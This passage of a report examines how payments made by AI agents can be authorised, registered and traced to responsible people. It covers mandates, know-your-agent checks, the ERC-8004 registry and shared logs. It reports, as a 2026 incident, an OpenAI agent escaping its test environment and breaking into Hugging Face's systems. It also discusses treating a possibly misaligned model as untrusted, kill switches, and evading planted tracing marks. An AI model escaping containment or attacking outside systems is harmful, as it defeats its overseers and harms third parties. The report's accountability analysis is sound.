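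Even a complete record of sub-agents would omit some of the parties that shaped the purchase. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, notes that an agent may rely on another company's model, an outside data provider and a wallet operator, each of which depends on further suppliers. He argues that checking whether an account was authorised to pay is no longer enough, and that someone must also establish whether every economically important step stayed within what the principal allowed. An identifier on the final payment can't show this, but it gives an investigator a starting point.

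A change of model is harder to see. If a developer replaces the model behind its shopping agent, the key, the token requestor ID and the wallet address can all stay the same. The bank then goes on trusting the agent because of a year of good payments that the new model didn't make. Keeping the same identifiers makes sense for deciding who pays for a mistake, because the same company is still responsible. But it leaves a serious gap in early warning, because the new model may well behave differently. An unchanged agent can also be mistaken for a new one if its key changes.

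Instance IDs don't solve this by themselves, because a session can continue after the developer has changed the model. The agent card that Chan and colleagues proposed has an entry for the underlying system, and the simplest remedy would probably be to keep a dated history of that entry. A bank could then treat a new model as an insurer treats a new driver on an old policy. The developer would have to keep the history accurate, and neither a card payment nor an x402 payment would show whether it was.

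There is also no agreed definition of an agent. Gong's definition is software that can start or shape a transaction on someone else's behalf. A simple script that can move money may therefore count, while a highly autonomous customer-service bot that can't commit anyone to anything does not. This definition suits a bank, because its losses depend on what the software can spend, not on how clever it is. But it would include many of the scripts that Hodge tried to filter out of his x402 figures. Mastercard's code 08 covers only payments made through Mastercard's own programme. Counts of "agent payments" using these three approaches could differ enormously, even if each was done honestly.

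### Adoption in late 2026

The card networks have announced many first purchases by agents but few totals. According to PaymentsJournal's *Mastercard upgrades agentic commerce platform ahead of the holidays*, Mastercard planned to make Agent Pay available to all its US cardholders by the 2025 holiday season, starting with customers of Citi and U.S. Bank. A cardholder with access may never use it, however. Mastercard has since reported live purchases in several markets, including Thailand and Latin America, and says certified agents' payments now run in ordinary production systems.

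Banks describe these purchases as tests. After the first ones in Latin America in March 2026, Sinead O'Connor, head of consumer banking at the Mexican bank Banamex, called them "just a starting point" in Mastercard's announcement and said issuers' controls still had to develop. Visa has a programme that helps banks test agents' payments. PYMNTS's *Visa Debuts Agentic Program to Help Banks Test AI Payments* describes one trial in which an agent bought a book with a Visa credential that Santander had issued in Spain.

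In April 2026, Visa also launched Intelligent Commerce Connect as a pilot with partners including Amazon's cloud business and aimed to make it generally available in June. Mastercard's guide cites a Visa forecast of "millions" of agent-initiated transactions by the 2026 holiday season. Visa handles about 770 million transactions on an average day, so even ten million from agents would be only about 1.3% of one day's total.

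Anyone can count x402 payments, but nobody can say how many of them agents made. Mastercard is better placed to give a figure because it has had a code for Agent Pay in its authorisation messages since April. It could publish the number of payments that carry the code without naming customers.

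## What would a know-your-agent check verify?

A card-network signature shows which company registered an agent. A bank or merchant may also want to know whom the agent is acting for and what that person allowed it to buy. A know-your-agent (KYA) check is meant to establish both. It is unclear who adapted the term from "know your customer", but David Birch and Jelena Hoffart used it in the title of a 2025 article in the *Journal of Digital Banking*. According to GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), they argued that banks would soon need an industry-wide way to verify what an agent may do and whether its user had given it those rights. GLEIF, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, manages a worldwide system of identifiers for companies and other organisations.

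People now use "know your agent" for several different checks. Davidovic and Tourpe use it in three senses in their IMF note. In their table of payment functions, it means authenticating a piece of software as an actor in its own right. When they describe Visa and Mastercard, it means telling legitimate agents from malicious bots. In their advice to the public sector, it means verifiable identities, required by regulators, that link "financial bots" to legal entities. These checks can give different results. For example, a shop might accept an agent as legitimate because a well-known company had registered it, but still not know whom the agent was buying for.

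Specialists also disagree about whether the check needs to identify the agent. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, would give agents their own identities and credentials, separate from those of users and devices. GLEIF doubts that anyone can agree on such identities soon, because an agent is a changing assembly of models, tools, data sources and sub-agents. It prefers to confirm at each step that someone with the right authority delegated the action. That may be enough for a bank deciding whether to make one payment, but it would not let an investigator follow one running agent across several banks.

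The various uses of the term come down to four questions.

| Question | What could answer it | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | A signature made with a registered key | Whether the developer has changed the model, and how many copies share the key |
| Who is its principal? | A credential that leads to a verified person or company | Whether that person knows what the agent is doing |
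| What may it do? | A signed mandate and a check that it is still in force | Whether the principal meant to allow this particular purchase |
| Is it still behaving as expected? | Tests, payment monitoring, proof of which software is running | What the agent is trying to achieve |

Developers have made most progress on what an agent may do, and least on whether it is still behaving as expected.

### From an instruction to a signed payment

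*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, January 2025) sets out much of the reasoning behind mandates. According to GLEIF's summary, the paper separates authentication, authorisation and auditability. When an agent buys the $30 book, authentication confirms who is making the request. Authorisation determines what the agent may buy and which accounts it may use. Auditability lets the shop, the bank and the buyer check later that nobody has altered the records. South and colleagues also want agents to identify themselves as AI.

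They compare two ways to carry this information. One is OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people log in to one service with an account from another. It already works across the web, but an agent that deals with many services may need a separate sign-in for each. The other is a verifiable credential, a signed digital statement that its holder can present to different services, with less need for a central provider to vouch for everyone.

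Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) later in 2025, with a group of payment companies. They wanted to let an agent prove its authority, let the merchant verify what the user wanted, and establish who is responsible after a fraud or mistake. Davidovic and Tourpe treat AP2 as the core mechanism for authorising agents' payments. A purchase would run roughly as follows:

1. The buyer tells the agent to get the latest book on some subject for no more than $40.
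2. The agent's software turns this sentence into a structured, machine-readable statement of what to buy and within what limits.
3. The buyer signs. They can wait until the agent has found a particular book and confirm that order, or sign the rules in advance and let the agent buy when it finds a match.
4. The agent presents the signed mandate with the order. Rule-based software compares the two, and either authorises the payment or refuses it and sends it back to the agent for revision.
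5. The money moves by an ordinary payment method, or in stablecoins through an x402 extension.

The signed records should make it hard for the buyer to deny approving the purchase, or for a merchant to invent an approval. Davidovic and Tourpe add that authorisation then rests on the user's explicit consent and not on what a model inferred, but this is only partly true, because a model may have drafted the statement that the user signed. The signature protects the mandate from later changes but not from a bad translation in step 2. If the agent took "latest" to mean the latest printing of a ten-year-old book, the mandate would be valid and the purchase wrong. A buyer who confirms the particular order could notice the mistake before the agent pays, while one who signed the rules in advance would not see the order until afterwards.

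### A spending cap, an expiry date and a revocation

Suppose the finance director of a furniture company signs a mandate on 1 March. It lets a purchasing agent pay two named timber suppliers up to $10,000 a month in total, and it expires at the end of 30 June. The company's payment provider checks each payment request against the mandate.

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | The agent requests $6,000 | Paid, leaving $4,000 for March |
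| 18 March | The agent requests $5,000 | Refused, because the March total would reach $11,000 |
| 2 April | The agent requests the $5,000 again | Paid from the April allowance |
| 8 April, 10:00 | The director notices a duplicate order and revokes the mandate | No further payments should go through |
| 8 April, 10:20 | The agent requests $3,000 | Refused if the provider checks for revocations live, but paid if it relies on a list it copied at 9:00 |
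| 1 July | The agent requests $2,000 | Refused, even by a provider that missed the revocation, because the mandate has expired |

GLEIF explains the difference between these checks by separating a mandate's document from its state. The document lists the suppliers, the cap and the expiry date, which stay the same after the director signs, so the provider can keep a copy. The state is how much the agent has spent and whether the director has revoked the mandate, and it can change between any two payments. Checking the state before every payment takes more work as payments multiply and as mandates pass through more parties. Relying on a saved copy of the state takes less work but leaves a period in which a revoked agent can still pay. GLEIF leaves open how long that period should be and who should bear the losses in it. Twenty minutes may be tolerable for timber invoices, but an agent that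 buys data at one cent a query could make many payments in that time.

Some parties that need the state may also not have it. A card issuer knows how much credit a customer has left, but GLEIF points out that on open payment networks no single intermediary holds the equivalent record of an agent's authority. If the purchasing agent used two payment providers that did not share their totals, it could spend $10,000 a month through each, and every payment would pass that provider's checks. A cap therefore limits an agent's total spending only if every provider subtracts from the same total.

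### Tying a mandate to a company

The furniture company's suppliers might also want proof that the person who signed the mandate was its finance director. GLEIF proposes an Agent Mandate Credential for this purpose in its working paper, dated September 2026. The credential would extend the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a code that regulators around the world already use to identify organisations. GLEIF also has a digitally signed version, the verifiable LEI, which can show that a named person holds a certain role in an organisation. The new credential would link the agent to that person and organisation.

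In GLEIF's example, a chief financial officer issues a credential to an agent that exchanges currencies for the company. The credential sets a limit on each transaction and is valid for a set period. It could also list the types of action the agent may take and the parties it may deal with. The officer's key record contains the agent's cryptographic identifier from the start, so the agent's identity is always tied to a human.

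To make a payment, the agent sends the payment provider its instruction along with the company's identifier, the officer's role credential and its own mandate. The provider verifies the links from company to officer and from officer to agent, confirms that the officer has not revoked the mandate, and checks that the transaction is within its scope. It makes the payment only if all these checks pass. The agent does not handle the company's account passwords, and each action leaves a signed record.

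This would answer the question about the principal more fully than a card network's registration of the agent's developer does. It suits payments between businesses, the main use the contributors have in mind. The shopper who wants a $30 book would not normally have an LEI, so a consumer version would need some other proof of identity.

The design is also unfinished. The paper is inconsistent about whether the new credential contains the limits on what the agent may do, or only identifies the agent and is linked to a separate credential that lists them. Nobody has defined the new credential's exact format or a standard way for payment providers to check it, and GLEIF acknowledges that the idea cannot scale without a standard check. The design also leaves open whether an agent could pass part of its mandate to a sub-agent or a human would have to issue each sub-agent's mandate. The paper is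 not an official GLEIF position. Its contributors include GLEIF staff and people from companies that build identity and blockchain products, so they have some interest in a solution built on GLEIF's identifiers.

Even a complete mandate could not show whether every payment should go through, because a supplier may come under sanctions the day after the director signs. The paper therefore leaves the final decision to a "policy engine", software that applies current rules at the moment of payment. The buyer's bank, the payment network, an identity provider, a payments start-up or the company itself could run it. GLEIF discusses this choice in terms of cost, regulation and commercial interest, but it also affects who sees the payments that an agent attempted and could not make. If the company runs the engine, outsiders may see only the payments that succeeded.

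GLEIF also describes a design by Terminal 3, a security company, that treats the AI model as untrusted. The model plans a payment, but separate software on secure hardware holds the keys, applies the rules and signs. A misaligned model could request a forbidden payment but could not sign it. It could still make any payment the rules allow, including one for a purpose its principal had not imagined.

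### The IMF staff note

In a note published in April 2026, Davidovic and Tourpe raise the possibility that regulators will require agents to have a link to a legal entity. They start from the problem that payment systems have to be predictable, while the language models behind agents generate text by sampling from probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different actions. They therefore divide an agent's payment into three layers.

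In the intent and orchestration layer, the agent interprets what the user wants, compares offers and drafts an order. In the control and authorisation layer, rule-based software checks the order against the mandate, account limits and sanctions lists. In the settlement layer, a card network, bank system or blockchain moves the money without reinterpreting the instruction. The AI makes choices only in the first layer. Davidovic and Tourpe present this as a design principle, not a description of how all payment systems work today. The separation limits the damage from a model's mistakes only to the extent that someone has written rules to block them.

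They say regulators need to "consider the implications" of moving from know-your-customer (KYC) to know-your-agent (KYA) requirements, under which financial bots would have verifiable identities linked to legal entities. They credit this idea to the World Economic Forum. Their own reason is that fraud models rely on human habits, which help little when software starts the payment. A bank would need to verify both the agent's identity and the authority its user gave it.

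The note gives the views of its two authors, not necessarily those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management, so this should not be presented as an IMF demand. They write that they do not seek to "propose prescriptive policy measures", and they ask regulators to consider a requirement rather than adopt one. Despite that disclaimer, they are firmer about other measures. They say policymakers should monitor agents' payments in real time and maintain activity logs, and that a human should have to approve high-risk or high-value transactions.

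They also see drawbacks in these safeguards. People may react too slowly when many agents fail at once, and waiting for approval can disrupt a firm's plans for having cash when it needs it. Davidovic and Tourpe discuss "kill switches", which would stop an agent before it made an irreversible payment. They prefer several switches with graduated responses, because attackers could use a single central switch to shut down legitimate payments.

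### Is the agent still behaving as expected?

If a finance director signs an agent's mandate in March and a developer installs a new model in May, the bank can't learn about the new model from the mandate. GLEIF suggests limiting each mandate to a specific configuration of the agent and recording when that configuration had permission to act. The payment provider would then need proof that the agent is running the authorised configuration. The contributors list this among the problems that still need work.

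Watching what an agent buys is easier, but banks first have to learn what an agent's normal purchases look like. In *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026), Lev Brodsky, chief technology officer of the payments company FinteqHub, gives the example of a purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, with none of the usual signs of a person using a website. He explains that a fraud system would probably flag it, though it is routine for an agent.

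A joint project of Visa, Mastercard and Ant International, the payments group behind Alipay+, comes closest to including behaviour in a KYA check. According to IT Finanzmagazin's *Know Your Agent* (2026), the companies want their networks to recognise the same agents. Each agent would be traceable across networks to a validated operator, cardholder or company, and would have to meet common security and behaviour requirements to be certified. The networks would then keep monitoring its transactions and use the results to review its certification. Jiang-Ming Yang, Ant International's chief innovation officer, said that agents will need to be judged on their capabilities, behaviour and quality of execution as well as their identity.

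This could help with the agent that divides its spending among several providers, if the networks shared what they saw. But when Ant International announced the project in September 2026, the framework was only a plan. The companies were still exploring common principles, and each network would keep its own checks and make its own decisions. Their first aim also leaves a gap, because an "operator" may be the deployer rather than the principal. For example, tracing a shopping agent to the company that runs it does not identify the customer who sent it.

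### What the pilots tested

Two pilots have put parts of a KYA check into use, and Hong Kong has begun its own tests, according to PYMNTS's *Hong Kong Tests 'Know Your Agent' Controls in Payment Workflows* (2026). In October 2026, Visa started a live pilot with BILL and Billtrust, whose software helps businesses pay invoices and collect payments. In the pilot, an agent pays a buyer's invoices through suppliers' online portals. Billtrust recognises and authenticates the agent using Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, and BILL then completes the payment.

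The agent presents a payment token instead of shared login details, according to FinWave Japan's *Visa、法人決済自動化に向けた3つの新機能を発表 AI分析や不正対策・自動決済実証を推進* (2026). This avoids shared passwords, which don't let a supplier's portal identify who is using them. Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026) adds that no human has to authenticate the payment. However, the agent pays only invoices that the buyer has already approved, according to Bramwell's *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (2026).

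The pilot shows that an agent can identify itself to another company's system and complete a real payment. It does not test whether the agent can be trusted to decide what to pay. Daly reports no figures on how many payments the agents made, how often they failed or whether Billtrust turned away any impostors.

The other pilot came closer to testing a mandate. Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan Payments, worked with Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company. Hyundai Card's agent managed a euro account in Frankfurt under a digitally signed mandate and could request currency exchanges to keep it funded. A Kinexys agent verified that agent's identity and authority and compared each request with the mandate. It could then carry out the trade, refer it to a human or refuse it. Wee Kee Toh, global head of Kinexys Insights, told Daly that this phase involved one agent dealing with one other,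 and that later phases would involve one dealing with many.

The transfers in the test, which Hyundai Card declared a success, were simulated between fictitious foreign subsidiaries, as 홍 (2026) reports in *AI 혁신 '룰 메이커' 정태영⋯현대카드, 차세대 금융거래 기술 잇단 검증*. Hyundai Card planned the scenario and designed the agents' permissions and controls, while Kinexys developed both the agents and the security system that verified them. The test therefore shows that cooperating firms can make a mandate work between software they designed together. It provides little evidence that a mandate would work with an unfamiliar agent, and even less that it would work with one trying to get round its limits.

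Brodsky thinks KYA checks now need to become part of payment and anti-fraud systems. Until that happens widely, he expects agents' payments to remain limited to those a human has approved beforehand.

### A valid mandate with nobody behind it

A payment provider can verify every signature in a mandate and still not know whether a real person is in charge. A company identifier shows that an organisation is on a register, but the organisation may not do any real business. The officer named in a credential may be lending their name to someone else. A thief or an AI agent with access to the officer's key could issue a mandate that looked exactly like a genuine one.

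Companies already have a partial defence against this. One employee usually prepares a payment and another approves it, and GLEIF wants mandates to support several signatures too. A thief, or an agent, would then need more than one key. This would not help if the same person controlled all the keys, as the owner of a shell company might.

GLEIF also suggests grading mandates by how the delegation was verified, how precisely the mandate defines the agent's powers and how recently anyone checked whether it had been revoked. A bank could accept a weak mandate for a $30 book and require a strong one for a large transfer. Liability might also depend on the grade, much as it depends on the strength of customer authentication in card payments. Nobody has written these grades yet, so providers have no common way to tell a carefully checked mandate from one created with a few clicks.

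The objection is strongest against treating a mandate as evidence of supervision, because an honest finance director may sign a broad mandate and never look at the agent's payments again. Even if the officer who signed it was careless or dishonest, a mandate still gives an investigator a name and a company to start with, which an anonymous wallet does not.

### Does the law recognise delegation to software?

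In law, an agent is ordinarily a person or firm that can act for a principal, and calling software an agent does not make it one. Most payment rules require an order to come from the account holder or a legally recognised agent, but a buyer who signs a mandate for any suitable book under $40 has not told anyone to pay a particular shop $30. The buyer has approved a class of payments in advance rather than each one, which Davidovic and Tourpe call structural authorisation. They think the law needs a workable concept of it. For example, if an AI agent makes up a detail and sends money to the wrong place, existing rules make it hard to decide whether the payment was unauthorised or the customer was negligent.

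GLEIF sees less need for new law than for tools to prove who authorised what. It cites the legal scholar Chris Reed, who argues that existing law is adequate and that contracts should normally determine what authority a user gave an agent. It also cites the practising lawyers Mollod and colleagues, who expect courts to look first at the agent's terms of service. Those terms will probably shift as much responsibility as possible to users, though consumer law may limit this. A contract that clearly states who bears losses can therefore still be unfair.

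GLEIF accepts that in many jurisdictions machines cannot act as legal agents for a business, and that a responsible human must remain in the chain of accountability. It thinks the person who signs a mandate could meet this requirement even if nobody is watching when the AI agent pays. A credential cannot prevent a court in a particular country from disagreeing.

The legal gap probably matters least when an agent stays within a clear mandate, because a court could treat the software as a tool and the payment as the principal's own. It matters more when the agent exceeds its mandate and the provider pays anyway, or when the customer gave the agent a bank password that the account's terms forbid them to share. Thomas Hardjono of MIT, one of South's co-authors, counts five parties to a typical agent payment: the consumer, the AI provider, the cloud company that hosts the agent, the start-up that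 connects it to the payment system, and the bank. Unless a contract or a statute sets out their duties, it is unclear what each owes the others when the agent acts on its own.

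## Can registries and logs trace a payment to a responsible person?

Someone has to identify those five parties before a court can decide what they owe one another. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* calls this a bottleneck. Scholars disagree about whether users or developers should pay for the harm an agent does, but they all assume that the agent has already been identified.

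Suppose an agent rents a server, which then sends thousands of fake invoices. A victim complains to the hosting company, which gives the police its record of the payment. To find a responsible person and establish what happened, the police need to connect six things: the payment, the agent's identifier, the registry entry for that identifier, the deployer, the principal, and a log of the agent's instructions and actions.

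If the agent had paid nothing, because it used a free trial or broke into someone else's server, the police would have to start from network traffic. If the payment carried no identifier, it would look like an order from the cardholder, who might truthfully deny placing it. If it carried an identifier but there were no registry, the police would have a valid signature but couldn't tell whose key made it.

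The deployer can stop the agent and look up the customer. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer is their own deployer, so no company can do either. A deployer that knows its customers only by email address can close an account but can't tell the police whom to question. Without a log, the police might find the right person but not know whether that person asked for the fake invoices, a malicious web page redirected the agent, or the agent came up with the scheme itself.

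Police can skip much of this chain when an agent pays by card, because the bank can name the customer, who will often be the principal. Gong points out that in decentralised finance, software can trade from a wallet without opening an account or passing identity checks. Registries can therefore help most when an agent pays from a self-custodied wallet.

They may also save time. *Who Owns This Agent?* points out that each case needs a separate investigation across several organisations, so saving time matters more as the number of cases grows.

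### Three kinds of registry

| | Card network's directory | Open blockchain registry | Legal registration (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits agents | Visa or Mastercard, after certification | Nobody. Anyone can register by paying a transaction fee | A government agency, or a registry that the law recognises |
| What the registry verifies | The developer's business details and how its agent handles identity and card data | That the owner controls the wallet it names | That a person or company will answer for the agent |
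| Who can search | Shops and their suppliers can look up a key. The network holds the company's details | Anyone | Anyone, or only those with a legal reason, depending on the proposal |

A card network's directory is useful to shops because the network can check developers and later remove them. But the directory identifies the company behind an agent, not that company's customer. It also serves the network's own members. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that private registries can manage only the legal relationships among their members and the parties to a transaction. The people who received fake invoices are neither, so they would have no contract entitling them to an answer from Visa or Mastercard.

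Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University, has called for public registration of AI agents since at least *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, a 2024 commentary in Fortune. Her model is the company register, where someone who wants to sue a company can look up its legal name and the address where it accepts court papers, without having to find the shareholders. Hadfield wants a similar register for AI agents that can sign contracts, hire people and run a business with little supervision.

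Hadfield would enforce registration through the businesses that deal with agents. Employers already face penalties if they don't check that a new worker may legally work, as do banks that don't check that a company is registered. Similarly, a hosting company would have to check an agent's registration before renting it a server. If the authorities revoked the registration, every law-abiding host would have to turn the agent away, which is why she describes registration as a kind of off-switch. Revocation would not stop an agent from renting from a host that ignored the rule.

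In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes relying on incentives instead, with three tiers of registration on a blockchain-based registry. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier. Standard registration adds specified details, including the agent's function, responsible deployer, data access and degree of autonomy, and offers legal protections in return. Full registration requires a surety bond, which is money that a victim could claim, and a contract that sets out how to resolve disputes. The protections draw on the limited liability of company owners. That could leave a victim without full compensation, so Werbach would let courts look behind the registration and hold the owners liable, as they sometimes do with companies. He expects the records to help insurers price the risk of covering agents, and thinks the system could then sustain itself without a government mandate.

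The incentives would probably attract firms with assets to protect. Fraudsters have little use for limited liability, so a voluntary registry would be weakest in the cases that most interest the police. Hadfield's version is more likely to work against fraudsters because it also binds the honest businesses they buy from.

Even a compulsory registry might identify someone whom the law does not hold responsible. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that few legal systems make people liable for actions they could not foresee or prevent. Ordinary agency law also limits a principal's liability to what the agent had, or appeared to have, authority to do. If the principal told the agent only to "make money from my website", a court might find that sending fake invoices went beyond that authority. One alternative is to make the agent a legal person that can be sued, but then it would need its own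 assets for a court to seize.

The EU's database of high-risk AI systems is probably the closest thing to a legal registry in force. It records that a system exists and who provides it, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) criticises it for not linking that record to what the system does when it runs. The database also leaves out agents whose uses are not listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, which the paper describes as "probably the majority". The paper proposes registering the documents that define an agent's authority, along with the person who answers for the agent.

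The traceable ID that Hadfield and colleagues proposed is more private. The identifier would be pseudonymous, and a neutral third party could hold the sensitive details in escrow and release them only through a legal process after the agent had caused harm. The entry could also include an "agent bill of materials" that lists the underlying models, the tests they have undergone and the agent's provider. If someone kept it up to date, this list would help when a developer changes the model but keeps the same key.

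They argue that industry could start building this with existing standards and without new legislation. The registry should also keep up with agents that people copy, split and merge, and that may exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. This is harder, and company registers have never had to work nearly that fast.

### What an open registry contains in practice

The legal registries are proposals, but an open registry has been running since January 2026 under ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. An owner who registers an agent receives a numbered token, which can point to a file that describes the agent and its services. The entry also lists a wallet where the agent receives payments. A second part of the system stores reviews. A third is meant to store independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had launched it on the main networks by mid-May.

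In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all 173,473 registrations and every review on three blockchains from the launch to 13 May 2026. They then downloaded the files the entries pointed to, checked whether each file followed the standard, and looked for related x402 payments.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
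| Entries with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Entries with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviewed agents left with no reviews once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

By these percentages, only about 12,000 of the 173,473 entries, or 7%, describe an agent that offers any service. The number that work may be lower, because an owner can declare a service that never worked. Many entries were registered in bulk. On Ethereum, fewer than 3% of registration transactions created almost half the agents, and 1% of wallets own more than half the agents.

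The first owner of an entry is also not always the person who runs the agent. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses. The blockchain records these transfers, so an investigator can trace an entry to its current holder, but only as an address. ERC-8004 doesn't require owners to give a legal name, and nobody would check one if they did.

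The reviews don't fill this gap. Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7% of reviews on each chain included no proof of payment and no link to a task. On Base, posting a review costs about a quarter of a cent, and one review is typically enough to raise an agent's average score above 90. The system stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but they can get around this by opening another wallet.

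To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers grouped reviewers' wallets by who had first put money into them. Investigators could use the same method to link an agent's wallets when its owner has tried to keep them separate. A shared source is only a lead, because many unrelated customers receive their first money from the same exchange.

Owners can also sell their entries. A buyer would acquire the agent's number and past reviews, although the system clears the payment wallet when an entry changes hands. *An Economy of AI Agents* raises the question of whether registries should permit such a "market for reputation", and whether an agent that once broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever. Investigators mainly need the registry to keep the date of each transfer, so that they do not blame a new owner for what the agent did under the old one.

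### When a stablecoin payment leads to one agent

Xiong and colleagues also tried to match x402 payments to registered agents. They found that the match is reliable only when the buyer pays a wallet directly and exactly one agent declares that wallet at the moment of payment.

When several registered agents have declared the same wallet, a transfer into it does not show which of them was being paid. Suppose agent A declares a wallet on 1 May and agent B declares the same wallet on 3 May. A dollar paid into it on 2 May is for A, since no other registered agent is using the wallet yet. A dollar paid on 4 May could be for either. Xiong and colleagues therefore worked out which agents had declared each wallet at the time of each payment, and counted only the payments with one possible recipient.

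The effect of a shared wallet depends on who owns it. If one person owns both agents A and B, sharing a wallet makes little difference to the police, because both agents lead to the same wallet holder. If the wallet belongs to a platform that runs agents for a thousand customers, the police can trace the payment to the platform but have to ask it for the customer's name.

Escrow breaks the link more thoroughly. Here the buyer pays into a contract on the blockchain, which releases the money once the agent has done the work. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found 669 reviews that cited a particular x402 payment. In 668 of them, the money had gone to the same address, a shared escrow contract belonging to the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system through which agents sell services. The trail then fails in three places:

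1. Every buyer pays the same escrow address, so the address does not show which agent the payment was for.
2. The deposit carries no job number. The contract later records that a job has its funding, but not which deposit supplied it.
3. When the work is done, the contract pays an address that the seller gave for that job. In the researchers' data, none of these addresses matched a wallet that an agent had declared in the ERC-8004 registry.

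The platform that runs the escrow may have private records that would fill these gaps, but an investigator would need the company's cooperation to get them, much as with a bank.

An ERC-8004 entry lists the wallet where an agent gets paid, but the agent can spend from any wallet. The method can therefore help to find an agent that sold something, but it won't identify the agent that rented the hosting company's server unless that agent paid from its declared wallet. The data are also slightly ambiguous, because an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer that the payer authorised by signature.

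### Tracing an agent through what it reads

If the agent is not in any registry, the company that supplies its AI model may still be able to trace it. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a method for agents that use a model over the internet. The police, or another authorised body, put distinctive text where the agent will read it and note the time. They then ask the model company to search its records from that short period for the text. If it appears in a session, the company can see which account was running the agent.

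A made-up reference code is enough for an agent whose owner isn't hiding. In the researchers' tests, the search found every such code that reached the model unchanged. A careful criminal could destroy the code by using software to reword everything before the model sees it, so the researchers also tested marks that survive rewording, such as a particular combination of tone and topic. In the main comparison, they chose five of these marks from a longer list, kept the choice secret from the agent's owner, and counted a session as a match if a classifier detected at least three or four of them.

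They tried this on computer-generated conversations, web pages and a set of hacking exercises.

| What the agent was reading | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after the owner targeted the known list | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

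If a model company had 100,000 conversations under way during the search period, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce 1,500 wrong matches alongside the right one. Using nine marks and requiring six reduced the rate to 0.2%, but the search then found only 79% of the marked conversations and would still return about 200 wrong ones. The researchers present the result as a ranked list for staff to review, and it would be a poor basis for freezing accounts automatically. The figure for the hacking exercises is rough because it comes from only 150 unmarked sessions.

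None of the tests involved a payment, but the method could suit payments well. The researchers note that any long enough text will serve as a code if it is unique in the period searched. When an agent orders something, it usually reads a confirmation page with an order number. The hosting company could give that number and the time of the order to the police, who could ask model companies to search for it. Nobody would have to plant a code, and the search could be done after the agent had stopped running, as long as the model company still had the record.

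The search leads to an account with the model company. If a start-up built the agent, the account probably belongs to the start-up, and the police would still need the start-up's records to find the customer. The method does not cover people who run a model on their own machines, because no outside company has a record of what the model read.

### Whose records contain what

Each company involved in the server rental holds some of the records. The deployer can record the customer's instructions, the steps the agent took and the tools it used. The hosting company has the order, its time and the internet address it came from, and knows what the server did next. The bank has a name it has checked, the amount and the merchant, but it can't tell what the agent bought or why. If the deployer rents its model from another company, that company has the model's input and output text but doesn't see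 what the agent then did with its tools.

In 2026, an OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed that something had gone wrong in one of its evaluations. *Who Owns This Agent?* recounts that the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. The attacking traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to learn that it should contact OpenAI.

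A shared identifier in everyone's records would make such connections much faster. For the server, the deployer might create a random reference, include it in the signed order and the payment, and save it in its log. The police could then ask each company for the entry with that reference. Without a shared reference, they would have to match entries by time and amount, which works for an unusual purchase but works badly for a $30 book.

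Some of this is already possible. Each x402 authorisation contains a nonce, and Xiong and colleagues could use it to find the exact transfer on the blockchain. If the seller and the deployer both saved the nonce, they could match their records to the public one. Card networks also give each transaction a reference that the shop's bank and the issuer can use to match it. However, no rule requires the deployer to save that reference next to the instruction that led to the purchase.

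The pseudonymous identifiers that Hadfield and colleagues propose could make it harder to match records. They call these identifiers "pairwise", which in web log-in systems means that each business receives a different identifier for the same user. If agents' identifiers worked this way, the hosting company and the bank would have different numbers for the same agent, and only the registry could connect them. This would stop businesses from combining their records about a customer, but no investigation could proceed without the registry.

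### How long the records last

A shared reference doesn't help if one company has deleted its entry. The EU AI Act explicitly requires companies to keep AI logs, but this duty does not apply yet. Under Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers of high-risk AI systems must keep the automatically generated logs that they control for at least six months. Financial institutions must keep them with the records that financial law already requires. Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, notes that Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. In the Act, a "deployer" is whoever uses the system in their work, which can include a business that this report would call the principal.

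These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

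These duties will probably never apply to most agents that shop or pay bills, because Annex III does not list shopping or ordinary payments. Their deployers can choose how long to keep logs, subject to privacy law and any other rules that apply.

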